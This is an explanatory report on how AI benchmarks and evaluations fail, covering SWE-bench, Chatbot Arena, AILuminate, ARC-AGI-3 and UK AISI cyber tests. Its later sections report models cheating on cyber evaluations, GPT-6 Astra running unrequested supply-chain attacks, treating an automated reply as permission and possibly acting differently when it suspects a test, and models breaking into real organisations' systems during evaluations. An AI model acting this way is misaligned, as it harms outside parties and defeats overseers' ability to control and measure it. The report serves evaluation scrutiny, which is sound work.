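The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model gets a report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write a fix. The fix must then pass all of a set of automated tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

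The software projects' own programmers wrote each of SWE-bench's tests to check one particular repair, so a different repair that worked equally well could fail. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove such cases by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 and published them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard part of model announcements.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had gone from 74.9% to only 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible. It picked out 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts and gave each to at least six software engineers. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

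- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair under any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra work. The programmers behind one repair had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three, but the model received a description of only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

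This comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500. The 59.4% rate shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model kept failing them, and a test that rejects correct answers is an obvious reason for repeated failure. Such tests are probably much rarer among the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently.

The 82 flawed problems are still a minimum. Tests can also be too lenient and accept bad repairs, but these would mostly be among the problems that models pass, which OpenAI left out of this audit.

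OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One problem's tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly when the project had added the setting.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. In the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or their official fixes. When given only the identification number of one problem, Gemini reproduced details of its description and fix.

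The flawed tests lowered scores and the memorized answers raised them, so nobody could tell from a score of 80.9% how good a model was at programming. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro

The data company Scale AI had released SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor, with longer tasks in four programming languages. It published 731 of the tasks. According to *What is SWE-bench Pro*, by the software vendor Verdent, another 858 are held out and 276 are private.

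*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published in February 2026, the day after OpenAI's recommendation, audited 100 randomly chosen public tasks with help from Claude and urged people not to switch. The most common fault was lenient tests that barely checked the requested function. One task required letting people sign up without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another, the tests copied a mistake from the project's own code, so a correct solution would fail.

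Others reached similar conclusions. A reader who commented on the audit had examined the whole public set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. He wrote that he had raised this in the benchmark's code repository and received no reply. In May, Datacurve reported wrong verdicts on about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, so it stood to gain from the finding.

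OpenAI published its own audit in July. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined each flagged task in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgments 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

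The best models had by then reached 80.3% on the public tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that failed all of those could score at most 70%, so the best models must have passed at least a third of them. Lenient tests account for some of this, and copying may account for more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

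### Secret and public questions compared

Because the questions were public, an outsider with no contract was able to test OpenAI's recommendation within a day. He could name the faulty tasks and quote their tests, and anyone who doubted him could look them up. A mathematician who suspected that a secret FrontierMath answer was wrong could do none of this, because Epoch wasn't free to tell her the question.

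But publishing the questions didn't lead to quick corrections. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI audited it, although others had already documented some of its faults. The errors in the lower tiers of FrontierMath, whose questions were secret, stood for slightly less time. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro more than four months after the first public warning. Checking hundreds of tasks is tedious and expensive, and an unknown critic can't make developers stop quoting a score.

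Epoch also repaired its benchmark, whereas OpenAI recommended that people stop relying on both programming tests. Epoch alone was responsible for FrontierMath and could issue a new version with new scores. Repairing the programming tests would not have removed the answers from models that had already learned them.

There is a strong case for keeping benchmark questions secret. All three models that OpenAI questioned had memorized parts of a public benchmark, while Epoch's comparisons found no clear sign of memorization on FrontierMath. Safety benchmarks with hidden prompts also rely on secrecy to prevent memorization. The secure enclave that AVERI and Google tried hides questions from the developer during a test, but it can't detect mistakes in the answer key.

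FrontierMath's original arrangement was harder to justify than full secrecy. Rival developers and independent mathematicians couldn't see the problems, while the company that had announced the record score could read most of the answers. Epoch could have kept the questions out of training data without giving one developer privileged access.

Glazer suggested collecting about 30 new problems a month, testing every model on them immediately and then publishing them. This would have some of the benefits of both private and public problems, because models couldn't have trained on them before the test and anyone could check the marking afterwards. It would require a steady supply of good problems, which are expensive to write.

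Epoch AI has since tried questions that need no secret answers. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of problems that mathematicians haven't solved, with programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch charges for access to these programs but promises to grant it on uniform terms and "not exclusively to any entity".

In September 2026 Epoch AI added 68 problems that require a model to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Translating a problem into Lean can still introduce mistakes, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* says that some of its 18 new translations may contain errors. This approach suits mathematics better than programming, where it is often hard to state exactly what a correct solution must do.

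### Audits by a company whose models are scored

Outsiders had found many of the faults in the SWE-bench tests before OpenAI did. OpenAI's audits mattered more because it could pay several engineers to examine each problem, and because other developers had followed its choice of benchmark. But OpenAI also had an interest in the scores, since its own models were competing on both benchmarks.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had memorized answers, criticized a benchmark it had created, and later retracted its advice, so the results don't look like an attempt to flatter its models. Its reports also included examples that people could check against the public tasks, which is much more reassuring than an audit of secret questions would have been.

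The way OpenAI chose problems to audit is a bigger concern. A developer naturally investigates the questions its model gets wrong. It then finds tests that are too strict, and correcting them raises its score. Lenient tests get less attention because the model has already passed them. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with. Its filter for SWE-Bench Pro was broader and caught some lenient tests, but the engineers chose leniency as the main fault in only 9.4% of the public tasks. In the outsider's random sample, leniency was the most common fault. The two audits used different standards, so the choice of sample may explain only part of the gap.

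A random sample, reviewed by people who don't know which models passed, would avoid most of this bias. Any competent group could do this for the public part of SWE-Bench Pro without permission. Under the terms Epoch described in 2025, Epoch would need OpenAI's written permission to show such a group the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI had commissioned.

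## Ranking rules at Chatbot Arena, AILuminate and ARC-AGI-3

Even when a benchmark has no faulty questions, its scores depend on rules set by the ranking's operator. The operator decides which models take part, how many attempts each developer gets, which results appear and what software surrounds a model during the test. Rules like these led to public disputes at Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by popular vote, and at ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark that AVERI used in its trial with Google, assigns safety grades and keeps much more of its method secret than the other two.

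### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, receives two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. LMArena, which runs the site, converts these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, chatbot i beats chatbot j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j), where π is a chatbot's strength. LMArena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. It reports them on a scale like chess ratings, where a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time.

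The formula assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each chatbot's performance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that LMArena's rules broke this assumption in favour of a few large companies. The researchers examined 243 models from 42 developers and about 2 million votes, most of which LMArena had published. They added about 5,800 battles collected from the site and records from models entered by Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

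Most of the co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed this and explained that they had begun asking questions in 2024 because the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models too rarely. Other co-authors came from universities and a non-profit, and two of them had worked on the safe harbour proposal.

### Testing 27 variants and publishing one

LMArena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that read images. They found none from academic labs. A developer received the scores privately and could choose which variant to release, and LMArena listed only released models.

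This choice raises scores even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose a developer enters 27 variants whose true score is 1200. Because a limited number of people vote on each, the measured scores vary randomly. If the standard error is 10 points, about two-thirds of the scores will fall between 1190 and 1210. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will score about 1220. The developer will appear to be 20 points ahead of an equally good rival that entered one model.

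Most of the gain comes from the first few extra attempts. With the same standard error, two variants give an expected bonus of about 6 points, ten give 15 and fifty give 22. Singh and colleagues recommended a limit, for example three variants at a time, which would still allow a bonus of about 8 points. They also wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, which would let readers see how many attempts a developer had made.

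Real variants differ in quality, so some of the gain is genuine. If the true scores of the 27 variants also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best measured score will be about 28 points above their average, and about half of that will reflect a better model. LMArena reasonably argues that helping developers find their best model is useful. But "better" means more popular with Arena voters, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects those voters like.

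Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, about 20 points either way. That's true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from this random error.

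LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. In their paper, Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose themselves. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would still be enough to pass a close competitor.

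### Who gets the users' prompts

Each battle gives the developer a real user's prompt as well as a vote. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt sent to the model. If another company hosts the model, as often happens with open models, the developer may have to request the data and can get only 20% of it.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its models had appeared in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. One reason was that LMArena showed some models far more often than others. On at least one day, a Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, ever appeared in more than 3.3%.

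LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also accused Singh and colleagues of understating the share of open models as 8.8%, when LMArena put it at 40.9%. The two sides disagreed mostly about labels. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with downloadable weights, and the two groups total 38.6%.

To test whether Arena data was valuable, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on data that was 0%, 30% and 70% Arena conversations, respectively. They then compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data hadn't made them better overall.

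LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a separate benchmark with no human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings closely match the Arena's, but a match across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena-style prompts. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style questions. It doesn't show how many points a developer would gain on the Arena itself, or that any developer trained on the data to raise its score.

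Retiring models can distort the ranking too. LMArena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models. In their simulation, four models competed first mainly on one kind of task and then mainly on another. Withdrawing one model halfway changed the order of all four, because its old results no longer reflected the questions people were asking. Retirement affected about 88% of open models and 80% of closed ones, so the two groups differed fairly little on this point.

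### What LMArena changed

LMArena denied having a secret policy or favouring large companies. It said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as LMArena's system could handle. By its count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI, though some of these were part of the experiment. Even so, the rule mainly helps developers who know about it and have many variants to enter.

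LMArena's policy of September 2025 explicitly allows all developers to test multiple variants. It labels the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. LMArena also began publishing a list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods. It didn't ban the withdrawal of unreleased models or set a fixed limit on variants, and it still shares private results and conversations with developers.

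New votes reduce the selection effect because nobody chose the model for its results in them. If a model enters with a 20-point bonus from 3,000 votes and then receives 3,000 new ones, pooling all the votes cuts the bonus to about 10 points. After 27,000 new votes, it is about 2 points. LMArena could remove the bonus at once by counting only votes cast after release, but its policy doesn't say that it discards the earlier ones.

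New votes also can't help if the ranked model differs from the one people can use. Critics accused Meta of this with Llama 4, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results. LMArena's 2025 policy requires listed models to be publicly available.

### How AILuminate grades safety

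AILuminate tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm, hate and weapons of mass destruction. An MLCommons working group chose the categories by consensus. Anyone could join the group, but most members were researchers and engineers. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), who include academics and staff of Google, Meta and Nvidia, acknowledge in *AILuminate* that the group didn't hold a public comment period.

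MLCommons sends the chatbot 12,000 prompts, one at a time. A panel of AI models, some of which MLCommons trained on human judgments, decides whether each answer violates the standard. The grade depends mainly on how the chatbot's share of violations compares with a reference system's. The last column below assumes that the reference system gave 120 violating answers, or 1%.

| Grade | Rule | Violations out of 12,000 |
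|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers, whatever the reference | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference's rate | 13 to 60 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate | 61 to 179 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times | 180 to 359 |
| Poor | At least 3 times | 360 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two safest small models with relatively open weights and using the worse of their scores. At least two such models will therefore always earn "Good" or better. If small models become safer, an unchanged chatbot may get a lower grade the next time MLCommons tests it. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes "Good" as a competitive level of safety in one answer and as the minimum acceptable level in another.

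The standard also determines what counts as harm. A chatbot may give medical or legal advice if it adds a disclaimer. The graders don't check whether the advice is correct, so a response that gives the wrong dose of a medicine could pass. A chatbot that refuses every request could also pass, since the benchmark doesn't measure usefulness.

AILuminate's prompts imitate ordinary malicious or vulnerable users and people who know a few simple tricks, but not expert attackers. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to a model's responses and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A good AILuminate grade is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker.

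### What MLCommons keeps secret

MLCommons hides the official prompts to prevent memorization, but developers can prepare with a separate set of 12,000 practice prompts, a tenth of which are public. MLCommons also conceals the exact grading models and how it combines their results. A developer that had both could use them to filter out every response that would be marked as harmful, and its system could get a perfect grade without being perfectly safe.

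Secrecy makes grading mistakes hard to check. Ghosh and colleagues regard these mistakes as the largest source of error. They designed the graders to miss few harmful answers, so the graders wrongly flag many safe ones. The reference system has the same bias, which offsets much of the effect, but the margin of error can still span several grades.

Anyone can ask MLCommons to test a system, but only MLCommons publishes official grades. For the first release, it chose developers of wide public interest and also offered its sponsors a place in the results. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* let others quote the published grades but say that publishing results from a practice test is "strictly prohibited". The ban is a barrier to developers repeating a practice test until they get a grade worth advertising, but it also applies to critics who want to publish an unfavourable grade. The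 public prompts are licensed for reuse, so it is unclear how far MLCommons could enforce the ban.

A developer that disagrees with its grade can email MLCommons. The developer can't see which answers failed, but MLCommons offers to help if the official grade differs greatly from the practice one. Outsiders get even less information. MLCommons has a newer test of jailbreak resistance, still in draft, that focuses on open-weight models, and the report doesn't name them. Withholding the names may encourage cooperation while the method is unfinished, but it means customers can't use the results to compare products.

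MLCommons says the open process and outside prompt writers protect it from conflicts of interest, and that developers have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. The second claim is optimistic given how much effort developers put into Chatbot Arena.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs official tests on games it keeps private. In the foundation's Standard harness, the model has to decide what to write in its notes and carry forward from one move to the next.

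OpenAI objected to the official harness in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarized old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

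Five weeks later, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize reported scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on a new Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own methods for keeping reasoning and summarizing long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* doesn't credit OpenAI's complaint for the change, but the adapter has the two features OpenAI had asked for. ARC Prize now intends to publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

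ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare companies because every model gets the same minimal interface. The adapter shows what a model can do with features that its developer designed for it. Both are reasonable to measure. A customer who uses OpenAI's recommended settings will get a setup closer to the adapter version, which also cost less to run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling with a score of 99.9%. News coverage, including TNW's, compared this with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's Standard score would also be unfair. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

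The 99.9% was also the best of six adapter runs at different reasoning settings. The choice mattered little, because the other five scored between 96.7% and 98.6% and ARC Prize published them all. On the Standard harness, the same six settings scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. A draft announcement that OpenAI sent to journalists had given 98.6%, which matches the adapter run at the highest setting.

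According to TNW, OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI based on either score. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Yet OpenAI's announcement quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". He was referring to the number of actions Astra needed, which ARC Prize had measured with the adapter, but the quotation didn't mention the harness.

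### How outsiders can challenge each ranking

OpenAI could make its case in July because ARC Prize publishes its testing software and some of its games. Anyone with access to the model and enough money can repeat that kind of experiment. ARC Prize also publishes replays of official runs, which let readers see where a model got stuck. Checking a score on the hidden games still requires ARC Prize's cooperation.

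Small teams have a harder time getting an official score. ARC Prize's policy limits its main ranking largely to commercial services that earn more than $10 million a month. Others can submit to a community ranking, but ARC Prize doesn't verify most of those scores. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run cost more than $17,000, and the policy doesn't explain the exception.

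ARC Prize accepts donations from AI developers but discloses them and says donors have no influence over testing. Staff with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about its models. Three outside academics review the policy, but not each result. ARC Prize also tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool, whereas LMArena gives them private scores and user conversations to help them improve their models.

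Outsiders could use Chatbot Arena's published votes to study how often each model appeared, but the experiment with identical copies required a company that could enter unreleased models. Singh and colleagues had that access through Cohere, which also gave LMArena a reason to question their motives. An academic group without its own model would have had to rely on the public records and whatever it could collect from the site.

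None of the three operators offers an appeal to an independent body. LMArena takes complaints by email or on its GitHub page, and disputed AILuminate grades go back to MLCommons. At ARC Prize, the academic panel advises on whether to remove a suspect score, but the board decides.

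## Government institutes and models that the public cannot fully test

Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena or play ARC-AGI-3's public games, but ordinary customers can't find out how well GPT-6 Astra can hack, because the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, can test such abilities much more fully because developers voluntarily agree to give them models before release, often with the safeguards off. The two institutes and a few private firms are among the only outsiders who can check developers' claims about the most dangerous abilities.

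### What the agreements provide

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US institute in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. MeriTalk reports that CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

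UK AISI has announced partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In 2024 it said it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. It also argued that state evaluators have a particular advantage because they can use national security information and expertise in tests. AISI still relied on developers to supply the models.

Early access can give evaluators more time to find attacks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI studied ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, before release and then attacked the released version. The team found two flaws but at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. After further work, it combined them with another technique in an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites. A team with only a few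 days might have stopped after concluding that the flaws were unusable.

The parties have announced much less about the terms of access than about its benefits.

| Question | What the parties have announced | What comes from other accounts, or remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| What do the institutes receive? | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards | Which version each developer supplied for each test |
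| For how long? | CAISI's May 2026 announcement gives no minimum | UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues |
| What do they publish? | UK AISI regularly posts results. CAISI's announcement contains no promise to publish | CAISI stopped publishing its reports in 2026, according to AP |
| Who may object? | Developers can decline to take part, since the agreements are voluntary | Whether a developer can delay or veto a report, and whether an outsider can contest one |

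In August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office.

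Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. AP's anonymous sources describe a reporting arrangement and don't claim that anyone altered a result, but people outside government can't rule that out because they can't read the reports. AP contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes the cars, publishes the data and sets standards. The White House also hasn't published its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

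### Cyber tests of Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to selected users. The company considered the model dangerous enough to launch an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics suspected the danger was exaggerated. Epoch AI recounts that some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

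UK AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and could compare it fairly with older models because it had run the same cyber tests since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes. The main test, "The Last Ones", was a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. It imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model had finished before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

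Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can do it, but give only a rough idea of how often. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would beat good defences.

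In December, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder cyber range it had built with the security company SpecterOps. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The range had automated protection but still no human defenders, and UK AISI had switched off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation.

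UK AISI also disclosed a mistake of its own that readers would not otherwise have known about. A faulty router setting had given the models a better starting position than the institute intended.

The private testing company Irregular, which also had special access, got more mixed results when it tested Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains on easy, medium and hard challenges, but the model solved none at the highest level, "Elite". Given these results, OpenAI's "Critical" rating looks less clear-cut than a perfect benchmark score would suggest, although OpenAI also relied on its own tests against hardened browsers and operating systems.

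### Conflicting evidence on Astra's behaviour

OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Part of the evidence is a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding tasks. The security firm Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that, across 54,218 tasks, Astra was flagged 34 times for more serious misbehaviour and Sol 73 times.

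UK AISI got the opposite ranking. It gave the models simulated security exercises with the cyber classifiers off and counted how often they completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people later install. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

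In the transcripts, Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. UK AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

Both sets of numbers can be right. OpenAI simulated ordinary programming work, in which serious flags are rare for both models. UK AISI based its test on earlier incidents and put the models in a situation where they might overstep. A model could easily be more careful than its predecessor at routine coding and less careful during a hacking exercise. Socket notes that Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials even in OpenAI's simulation. OpenAI's finding is useful to a customer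 who wants help with code, but its claim that Astra is "better aligned" looks too broad.

### Why outsiders can't repeat the tests

To settle this disagreement, a researcher would need Astra with its cyber classifiers off. With the public version, she would mostly measure how well OpenAI's filters work. UK AISI states that the models it tested in July are not commercially available in the configurations it used.

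She might not be testing the same product that other customers use. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful purposes) from users it flags as potentially high-risk, and someone who spends a week sending attack prompts is likely to be flagged.

She would also need UK AISI's simulated network or one as good, which is hard to build without a security company's help. Computing costs are a much smaller obstacle. A typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, which a university department could afford.

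Trusted-access programmes let selected users bypass some of the filters. OpenAI updated its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, when it launched Astra, and reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI decides who qualifies, just as Anthropic selected the users of Mythos. A security team can make a strong case for access because it can use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software, while a sceptical academic who wants to check the company's claims has less to offer the company.

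Even an approved defender might be unable to repeat UK AISI's experiments. Approval to look for bugs in one's own code does not necessarily include access to a version of the model without classifiers, permission to run simulated attacks for days, or the freedom to publish the results.

This matters more because the tests are difficult to get right. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a summary on its publications list. Another AISI study found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. A second team might choose a different limit or disagree about what counts as cheating. Epoch AI tried to assess Mythos from all the public evidence it could find, which is a reasonable substitute but cannot reveal a mistake in a private test.

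Open-weight models may eventually give outsiders a partial check. UK AISI found that recent ones performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Researchers could then test whether a model of that strength can defeat a hardened network, but they still couldn't verify what Astra itself did in September 2026.

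### The security case for restriction

Even if open models catch up within a year, restricting Astra can give people a few valuable months to repair software. While OpenAI was testing Astra on recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, the model found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI began disclosing them to the engine's maintainers. If anyone had been able to run Astra without filters that day, attackers might have found the same flaws before the maintainers could fix them.

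Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Even a fairly small share would include many companies. But he also warned against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that a model can reliably defeat any hardened organisation.

The tests can also be dangerous. On 25 July 2026, UK AISI started a routine cyber evaluation with the classifiers off and internet access on, so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. Some of the models acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) reports that UK AISI identified 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. UK AISI acknowledged that it hadn't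 told the models how they could use the internet, which may have contributed to the events.

In a separate accident, Irregular meant to keep its test offline, but a configuration error left the test connected to the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models on 23 July and later resumed them. Before the end of the month it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cyber evaluations. A third-party testing environment had been open to the internet by mistake. UK AISI's evaluation began two days after the halt, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was among the models that misbehaved in it, so the halt apparently didn't cover the institute, at least at first.

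Anthropic had a good reason to stop, because an evaluator that can't contain a model shouldn't run it without safeguards. But a halt like this suspends outside checks while the model may remain in use, and the developer decides when the checks resume.

These accidents strengthen the case for restriction, since a less experienced group might have taken longer than three days to notice. They also show that a developer's approval doesn't make a test safe, since all the evaluators involved had been approved. The problems came from internet access, faulty settings and incomplete instructions. Strict isolation and monitoring address those problems directly, and a university could be held to the same requirements as Irregular.

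OpenAI responded by reviewing how it handles outside testing, including how it agrees on scope and considers requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Clearer rules should prevent some accidents, but they will also give the company more say over the design of tests whose results may embarrass it. UK AISI announced security changes in October and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. It could also have its results checked independently by letting an outside team rerun a sample of tests on UK AISI's own machines. This would provide some replication without handing the unfiltered model to anyone new.

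### Scale AI as an authorised evaluator

CAISI had tried to widen testing by delegating it. In February 2025, then still the US AI Safety Institute, it chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale's research lab would develop the tests together, and Scale would run them. Developers of any size could take part and choose whether to share their results with the institute.

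In its announcement, Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities that were unlikely to keep up with demand. CAISI's small budget lends weight to this argument. But a developer that can keep a bad result to itself will probably share mostly good ones. Neither the announcement nor FedScoop's report describes a competition for the role or any criteria the institute used to choose Scale over other evaluators.

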